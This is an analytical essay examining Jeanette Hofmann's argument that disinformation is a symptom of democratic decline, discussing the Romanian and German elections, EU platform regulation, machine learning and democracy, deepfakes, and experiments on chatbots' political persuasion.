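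As with the feed experiments, small effects on individuals do not rule out large effects on society, a point Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) make about digital change in general. For instance, if politicians notice that lying no longer loses them votes and begin to lie more, everybody is exposed to more lies, and an experiment would miss the change. Ecker and colleagues' comparison with tobacco advertising relies on similar reasoning. Hofmann cannot easily reject this reasoning, because she too explains disinformation by changes in political norms and institutions, which experiments on individuals do not capture either.

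### Two elections that people blamed on TikTok

Romania is the most difficult case for Hofmann. In late 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom the media had largely ignored, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. His TikTok videos had probably reached millions of users, and there were signs that only Russian money and planning had made this possible. The authorities annulled the election. If the signs were correct, Georgescu found a mass audience without help from the established media, which would be unlikely if Hofmann's account is right.

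Still, millions of views don't show that millions of people changed their minds. Georgescu's videos could have gained as much from hidden promotion if everything in them had been true. This supports Schulz's observation that much of what people call disinformation has more to do with how content spreads than with whether it is false. Hofmann could also ask why so many Romanians were willing to vote for someone they hardly knew. A full answer may need both discontent, to explain why an outsider could win, and the TikTok campaign, to explain why that outsider was Georgescu.

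The German case supports her argument better. In the 2024 state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, many first-time voters chose the far-right AfD, whereas young voters had earlier leaned towards the Greens and the left. A common explanation was that the AfD is strong on TikTok, where young people spend a lot of time. Hofmann thought this "really falls short of the mark". She pointed out that the AfD has many voters in places where public transport has almost disappeared and the nearest doctor is 50 kilometres away, and that people in eastern Germany have good reason to be disappointed.

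This explains reasonably well why the AfD is strong in such places, but it doesn't explain well why young voters changed sides so quickly. Older people there have to travel just as far to the doctor, and bus services did not suddenly get much worse between two elections. Something else must have caused this rapid shift among the young. TikTok is one possibility, along with the pandemic, inflation and the war in Ukraine.

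### Can a symptom make the illness worse?

Hofmann's essay leaves room for disinformation and democratic decline to reinforce each other. She writes that indifference to facts both contributes to the erosion of democratic institutions and expresses people's alienation from them, so the slogan "a symptom, not a cause" oversimplifies her view. She concludes that disinformation is both a symptom and a component of a political agenda. She fears that parties could lose even their narrow agreement on basic facts, such as the existence of climate change or of an epidemic.

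"Symptom" is also a poor description of disinformation used as a strategy, because politicians choose to lie. The word fits their followers better, if they repeat a claim because they already feel alienated. By making the claim, the politicians use that alienation and probably deepen it.

Some research supports this second half of the circle. Darren Lilleker and Marta Pérez-Escolar (2023), as reported by Martini and Brodersen, see a connection between politicians' lies and falling trust in democratic institutions. People don't have to believe the lies to lose trust. It is enough that they doubt whether politicians ever tell the truth. Marlis Stubenvoll and colleagues (2021) found that people's trust in the media can fall when they merely think they have seen false information. According to Becker, Russia repeats even refuted stories to make people suspicious of all sources. HIIG notes that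 perceived disinformation reduces trust in institutions whether or not it is real, so official warnings about disinformation may cause some of the damage they are meant to prevent.

Those who regard disinformation as a cause can point to the same findings. *Gesamtgesellschaftliche Resilienz gegen Desinformation in Zeiten technologischen Wandels stärken* (Freihse, Rother et al., 2025) argues that it undermines trust and increases polarisation. Opinions also differ within Hofmann's own institute, the WZB. In its magazine, *Zwischen Fakten und Fiktion* (Klatt and Boese-Schlosser, 2023) describes disinformation as a profitable industry that threatens the stability of democracies, whereas *Gute Presse* (Ellis, 2023) is cautiously reassuring, at least about Germany.

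Platforms can also speed up the circle. Knüpfer told the Publix audience that the research, reduced to one point, shows that the right has an advantage on social media. Simple solutions and emotional language come across more clearly there, he said, and the right also benefits in how it organises. Christoph Neuberger, a communication scholar who spoke after Hofmann in Frankfurt, likewise saw an affinity between populism and algorithms that reward pointed statements. If they are right, two equally disillusioned groups of citizens would not have the same success online, and platforms show a distorted picture of the discontent in society. Hofmann can accept this, since she already assumes in her "training ground" argument that platforms influence which kinds of politics succeed. But she then has to count platform design among the reasons disaffection so often takes a right-wing form.

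### What to do about it

In the interview, Hofmann first proposes that lawmakers define illegal content clearly and that platforms remove it, without weakening freedom of expression. She calls this "straightforward", but her own criticism of the European Union's Digital Services Act suggests that it isn't. The act lets each member state decide what is unlawful, which gives governments wide power over speech, including governments that spread falsehoods themselves. Removing illegal content would also do little about what concerns her most, false claims by politicians, who can usually lie without breaking the law.

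She also says that the act mentions disinformation only in passing, never defines it, and deals only with illegal content in its legal text. The last point is too narrow, because platforms also have to identify the risks that their content poses to democracy and take suitable measures against them, as Iglesias-Keller explained at Publix. The weakness of this rule is that the companies assess themselves. Neuberger thinks the EU could use the rule to restrict them, provided researchers get the data to prove such risks. In January 2025 Hofmann wondered whether the European Commission would impose painful penalties at all if Trump threatened tariffs in return.

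Platforms mostly avoid judging whether a post is true. They look for what they call "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" by examining who sends which links to whom, how often and with which words. This may catch a network like Doppelgänger, but not a president posting from his own account. Schulz nevertheless recommends rules about how content spreads, for example on algorithmic amplification, whether accounts are genuine, and how easily users can pass posts along. Such rules appeal to a constitutional lawyer because the state does not have to decide what is true. Schulz also treats disinformation as a symptom, so accepting that diagnosis is evidently compatible with wanting to regulate platforms. Knüpfer would go further and prevent such huge companies from forming.

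Fact-checking achieves less than its supporters hope. Hofmann notes that much disinformation mixes true elements with a misleading framing and an appeal to resentment. People who share a claim to show allegiance have little reason to drop it after a correction, and Martini and Brodersen add that they may feel attacked. A source can also repeat a claim after it has been rebutted. In March 2022 the Russian defence ministry claimed that a German animal health institute was helping to infect migratory birds for use as biological weapons. The institute promptly published a rebuttal in *Science*, but Russian sources were telling the story again in May 2023. Iglesias-Keller still defends fact-checks because they give the public reliable information, even when they do not change believers' minds.

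Hofmann puts more hope in public debate. She follows the American political theorist Lisa Disch, who argues that disinformation becomes dangerous when people no longer have a functioning public sphere in which to question it. Disch's example is the Iraq War, which governments justified with intelligence reports that nobody outside government could verify. The example fits Hofmann's argument well because the false claims came from governments, before Facebook existed. To protect such debate, she wants political education, critical media literacy and new ways of funding journalism. She also mentions citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss a policy, but says they are hard to expand and may lack the necessary expertise.

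Better journalism would help citizens who are willing to trust it. But by Hofmann's own account, the people most attracted to disinformation reject quality journalism as part of the elite, and public money for newspapers could easily confirm their suspicion. If, as she suggests, people turn to the AfD partly because the doctor is 50 kilometres away and the bus no longer comes, her list of measures should also include local doctors and bus services. She may have left them out because Völker had asked only about regulating platforms.

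## What does this approach say about AI and democracy?

Hofmann has written much less about AI than about platforms, but she approaches both the same way. She regards AI as a technology that people are still shaping, and thinks its political effects depend on how they shape it. She makes this argument in most detail in *Machine Learning, Political Participation and the Transformations of Democratic Self-Determination* (2024), written with the legal scholar Iglesias Keller.

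They observe that democracy researchers often treat machine learning as a threat because it could violate fundamental rights or replace democratic decisions. They take these concerns seriously but think this research underestimates how far people can still change the technology and its relationship to democracy. Democracies constantly renegotiate rights and institutions, and machine learning is "far from reaching maturity", so its place in political life is also open to negotiation.

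### Machine learning and political participation

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples, whereas programmers write the rules for conventional software. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller prefer the term "machine learning" to "AI", which experts find hard to define. Some use "AI" only for whatever computer scientists will do next, and others doubt that AI exists. The narrower term is useful because a spam filter, a credit score and a chatbot pose different problems for democracy. However, the chapter's references stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and its argument applies better to systems that sort and predict than to chatbots.

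The first of their three cases is algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups systematically worse than others. Suppose an employment office trains a model on old records to predict who will soon find work. If employers used to pass over mothers, the model will rate mothers as poor prospects, and the office may spend less on courses for them. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller point out that developers make many choices when they build such a system. They select a learning algorithm, define what it should predict, compile the data and adjust the system during training. If the office had trained the model to predict who gains most from a course, the same records might have helped mothers.

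People are biased too. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller cite a study in which liberal justices of the US Supreme Court supported free-speech claims more than conservative ones did. In another, members of Brazil's Supreme Court were more likely to disagree with rulings reported by a female colleague. These findings undermine any simple contrast between biased machines and neutral humans, although a single model may decide far more cases than a single judge. Jungherr (2023) is more worried. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie*, he stresses that predictions rest on past regularities, so they can perpetuate inequalities that people are trying to abolish through politics. Developers can correct this, but only if somebody notices the problem and can make them act.

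The second case is automated decision-making, which public authorities already use to some extent. Murad Erdemir, who directs Medienanstalt Hessen, said in 2025 that Germany's state media authorities were using AI very efficiently against incitement, political extremism and violations of youth protection rules. Much depends on the procedure around such software, including whether an official checks each case and whether people can object. Parliaments and courts can change that procedure without changing the software, which is a good reason to call the relationship negotiable.

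The third case is the way AI produces knowledge. A government that wants to know what citizens think can hold a consultation, in which citizens choose what to tell it. It can also collect what people write online and have software look for patterns, a practice that the political scientist Lena Ulbricht, cited in the chapter, calls "scraping the demos". Analysts then decide what the posts mean, and the citizens may never find out that their posts were used.

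Hofmann and Iglesias Keller see researchers as active participants in these negotiations. They call research "performative" because it helps define how a society understands a new technology and can set standards for its legitimate use. For example, once researchers had measured algorithmic bias, lawmakers could regulate it and buyers could ask suppliers about it. Campaign groups and independent institutes do similar work. The chapter mentions Data & Society and AI Now in the United States, AlgorithmWatch in Germany and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, all founded between 2014 and 2018. More recently, HIIG presented a dataset of 98 AI projects that claim to serve democracy, so that researchers can test the claims.

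The European Union's AI Act is a fair test of how much such groups can achieve. After the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, AlgorithmWatch and other organisations jointly demanded that users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. The final law of 2024 requires this of public bodies and some companies. The organisations also demanded a complete ban on remote facial recognition in public places, but the law lets the police use it in certain cases. The groups did change the rules, but governments conceded least on demands that would have limited their own security powers.

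### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic images, audio recordings or videos generated or altered with AI. According to HIIG, Hofmann discussed in a 2026 interview on the Berlin station radioeins whether deepfakes are always intended to deceive or can also have legitimate uses. A report published by the Bundestag (2026) covers deepfakes in art, education, advertising and police work, as well as in blackmail and sexualised violence.

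Freihse and colleagues argue that generative AI has made a new kind of disinformation possible since 2022, with deceptively real videos and believable fake texts. In *Zwischen Brandherd und Feuerlöscher*, Rieger and Haim (2025) say instead that AI reinforces existing developments such as hate speech, polarisation and unequal participation. Hofmann's explanation of disinformation is closer to Rieger and Haim's view. In Frankfurt she said that social media offer good "formats" for politicians' disinformation. A deepfake could be seen as another such format, though Trump spread the story about cats and dogs in Springfield without one.

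*A new face of political advertising*, a study of synthetic images in the parties' social media campaigns for the 2025 German federal election, found that the AfD used many more of them than other parties. Most of the AfD's images were photorealistic, many had no clear label, and the party used them mainly for emotional and ideological messages. Every party could have used the same tools, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference, which is some evidence for Hofmann's approach. The AfD's strategy explains why it wanted these images, but AI allowed it to produce so many of them quickly and cheaply. Unlabelled, realistic pictures can also mislead people who don't share the party's views.

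### Watching systems that keep changing

If a system's effects depend on its present form, people outside the company need to be able to see that form. In *Towards platform observability* (2020), Hofmann and Bernhard Rieder argue that transparency, the usual demand of platform critics, is not enough for systems that learn. Publishing a feed's algorithm reveals little about what people will see, because the ranking also depends on data about millions of users and how they react. The company also keeps changing the system, so whatever it discloses soon goes out of date.

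They propose "observability" instead, meaning continuing, organised public study of how platforms behave, and set out three principles for it. Observers should examine platforms' effects on society as well as individual violations, follow a platform's behaviour over time, and build the capacity to produce knowledge together, since no single university or authority has all the necessary data and skills.

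Tests around the 2024 American election and the 2025 German election show what outsiders can learn about platforms. Some tested what platforms recommend to users who follow no accounts or who engage equally with different political content. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, the platforms still tended to show these users more right-leaning or far-right content. The tendency was strong on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram, and nobody could have discovered it just by reading a published algorithm. The organisation adds that the Digital Services Act does not seem to require platforms to be politically balanced, so the finding also illustrates why Rieder and Hofmann want observers to examine more than breaches of the law.

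Such studies often depend on the companies' goodwill. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended a project on Instagram, in which volunteers donated data from their feeds, after what it described as threats from Facebook. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to reduce this dependence. It gives researchers access to publicly visible data on very large platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national authority can also request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as risks to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

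Article 40 gives researchers more access to data than Rieder and Hofmann could count on in 2020, but it falls short of their proposal in some ways. Researchers must connect a request for internal data to a legally recognised risk, which narrows the questions they can ask. Access is tied to a particular project, whereas Rieder and Hofmann want ongoing observation. Journalists generally cannot get the internal data unless they work with a research organisation. The law also does little for researchers outside the EU. Deutschlandfunk's *Auch bei den Midterms treibt Künstliche Intelligenz Desinformationen an* (2026) reports that those who monitored bots and influencers before the 2026 American midterm elections faced obstacles, partly from the Trump administration.

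### Is machine learning still immature?

Hofmann and Iglesias Keller base part of their argument on the immaturity of machine learning. This is still true of the technology, since companies release new models every few weeks and keep changing what the old ones do, but more than a billion people now use AI, and their habits and the money invested are harder to change. People who ask a chatbot every day come to expect an answer within seconds, offices reorganise their work around one supplier's software, and investors want a return on the data centres they have paid for. Hofmann describes radio becoming less open in the same way.

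The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller wrote when there was more room to negotiate than there is now.

A company can retrain a chatbot within weeks and change what many millions of people read, whereas a parliament may need years to pass a law. AI can therefore be malleable without being open to democratic decision. The chapter's criticism of threat research still holds, because the harms are not inevitable, but a threat researcher could reply that AI is threatening precisely because a few companies can reshape it at will.

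### Can chatbots change votes?

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how much such choices by companies can matter. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published the larger one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in *Science*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 adults in Britain. The models talked with participants and tried to win them over to a position, and the participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100.

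Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on the scale. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make these claims less accurate.

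In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was roughly four times that of video advertisements in earlier American campaigns. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more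 inaccurate claims.

These results count against the view, which Hofmann is inclined to hold, that campaigns mostly strengthen existing opinions. People moved towards candidates they opposed after a single conversation. But the results also support the claim that the technology is malleable, since its persuasiveness depended heavily on how the researchers had trained and instructed it. The difference between the United States and the other two countries suggests that the political setting matters too, perhaps because most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump.

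The experiments do not show that chatbots have decided an election. The researchers recruited the participants and gave them a reason to keep talking, while a real campaign has to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot. If one voter in fifty did so and moved by four points, the electorate's average would change by less than a tenth of a point. Rival campaigns would also use chatbots and might cancel out some of each other's effect. A person who feels four points warmer towards a candidate usually still votes the same way.

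The owner of a chatbot that people already use for homework and recipes does not have to recruit anyone. If the owner gave it a slight political slant, it could reach a large part of the electorate for months, a scale that no experiment has tested.

### Who controls public communication

The political scientist Andreas Jungherr pays more attention to such owners than Hofmann and Iglesias Keller do. He examines how AI affects separate parts of democracy, namely political self-determination, equality and elections, and elsewhere adds the competition between democracies and autocracies. He warns against assuming that AI will be as successful in politics as in other areas. Votes, for instance, are harder to predict than purchases because people vote rarely and in secret. Like Hofmann, Jungherr distrusts sweeping statements about what "AI" will do to "democracy". An advantage of his framework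 is that each claim is about something researchers can check.

Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder argue in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena* (2023) that AI strengthens the intermediaries that control public communication. AI helps platforms select and remove posts on a larger scale, and generative AI also lets them produce content themselves. Few other organisations have the data and computing power to compete with them. Jungherr and Schroeder are not alarmist about digital media in general, and Schulz cites an earlier work of theirs as evidence that the effects of disinformation are much less clear than public debate suggests.

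Hofmann would probably accept most of this, since she wrote in 2019 about global corporations that control the infrastructure of political engagement. She differs from Jungherr and Schroeder in emphasis. In the 2024 chapter, she and Iglesias Keller stress that the relationship between AI and democracy is open, while Jungherr and Schroeder expect it to develop in a particular direction. The persuasion experiments support Jungherr and Schroeder on this point, because the people who train a model and write its instructions have the most control over how it persuades.

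### An inference: chatbots as a source of political information

Hofmann's approach can also be applied to people who ask chatbots about politics. The following is an inference from her work, not her own view.

Suppose a small town's maternity ward has closed, and a week before the state election a voter asks a chatbot why it closed and which party would reopen it. An account that treats technology as the driver of political change would start with the chatbot's answer and its effect on the vote. Hofmann's approach starts with why the voter asked a chatbot at all. Perhaps the chatbot fills a gap it did not create, because the local newspaper has shut down, the parties no longer hold meetings in the town, and the voter distrusts the public broadcaster.

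The same model could summarise each party's programme with links, refuse to discuss the election, or recommend a party, depending on how the company has trained and instructed it. Which response is best depends on what one expects of citizens, and Schulz shows that theories of democracy differ widely on this. For Joseph Schumpeter and Anthony Downs, voters only need to choose between competing politicians, so a short, accurate summary would serve them well. Habermas expects citizens to examine arguments and be ready to revise their opinions. By his standard, the chatbot should present the dispute about the ward, though the voter would still be discussing it with a machine and not with the neighbours.

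People then adapt to the chatbot. Its answer about why the ward closed relies on reporting, most likely by a local journalist. If readers get the story from the chatbot and no longer visit the newspaper's site, the paper loses income and sends fewer reporters to council meetings. The chatbot then helps cause the gap it was filling, and its later answers about the town will be worse. Meanwhile, parties begin to write their programmes so that chatbots will quote them favourably, and the company changes its product in response to what users ask.

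A chatbot is also harder to observe than a feed. Two neighbours may get different answers to the same question, and nobody else sees either answer. Following Rieder and Hofmann, researchers could ask several chatbots the same questions every day of a campaign and invite volunteers to donate their conversations. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would help them only in part, because it covers very large platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web does not clearly belong to either category.

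Researchers could test this inference by comparing towns where people have started using chatbots. If Hofmann's approach is right, trust and turnout should change differently in towns that still have a newspaper and active parties than in towns without them, and the changes should also vary with the kind of answer the chatbot gives. If chatbots change politics by themselves, the changes should be much the same everywhere.
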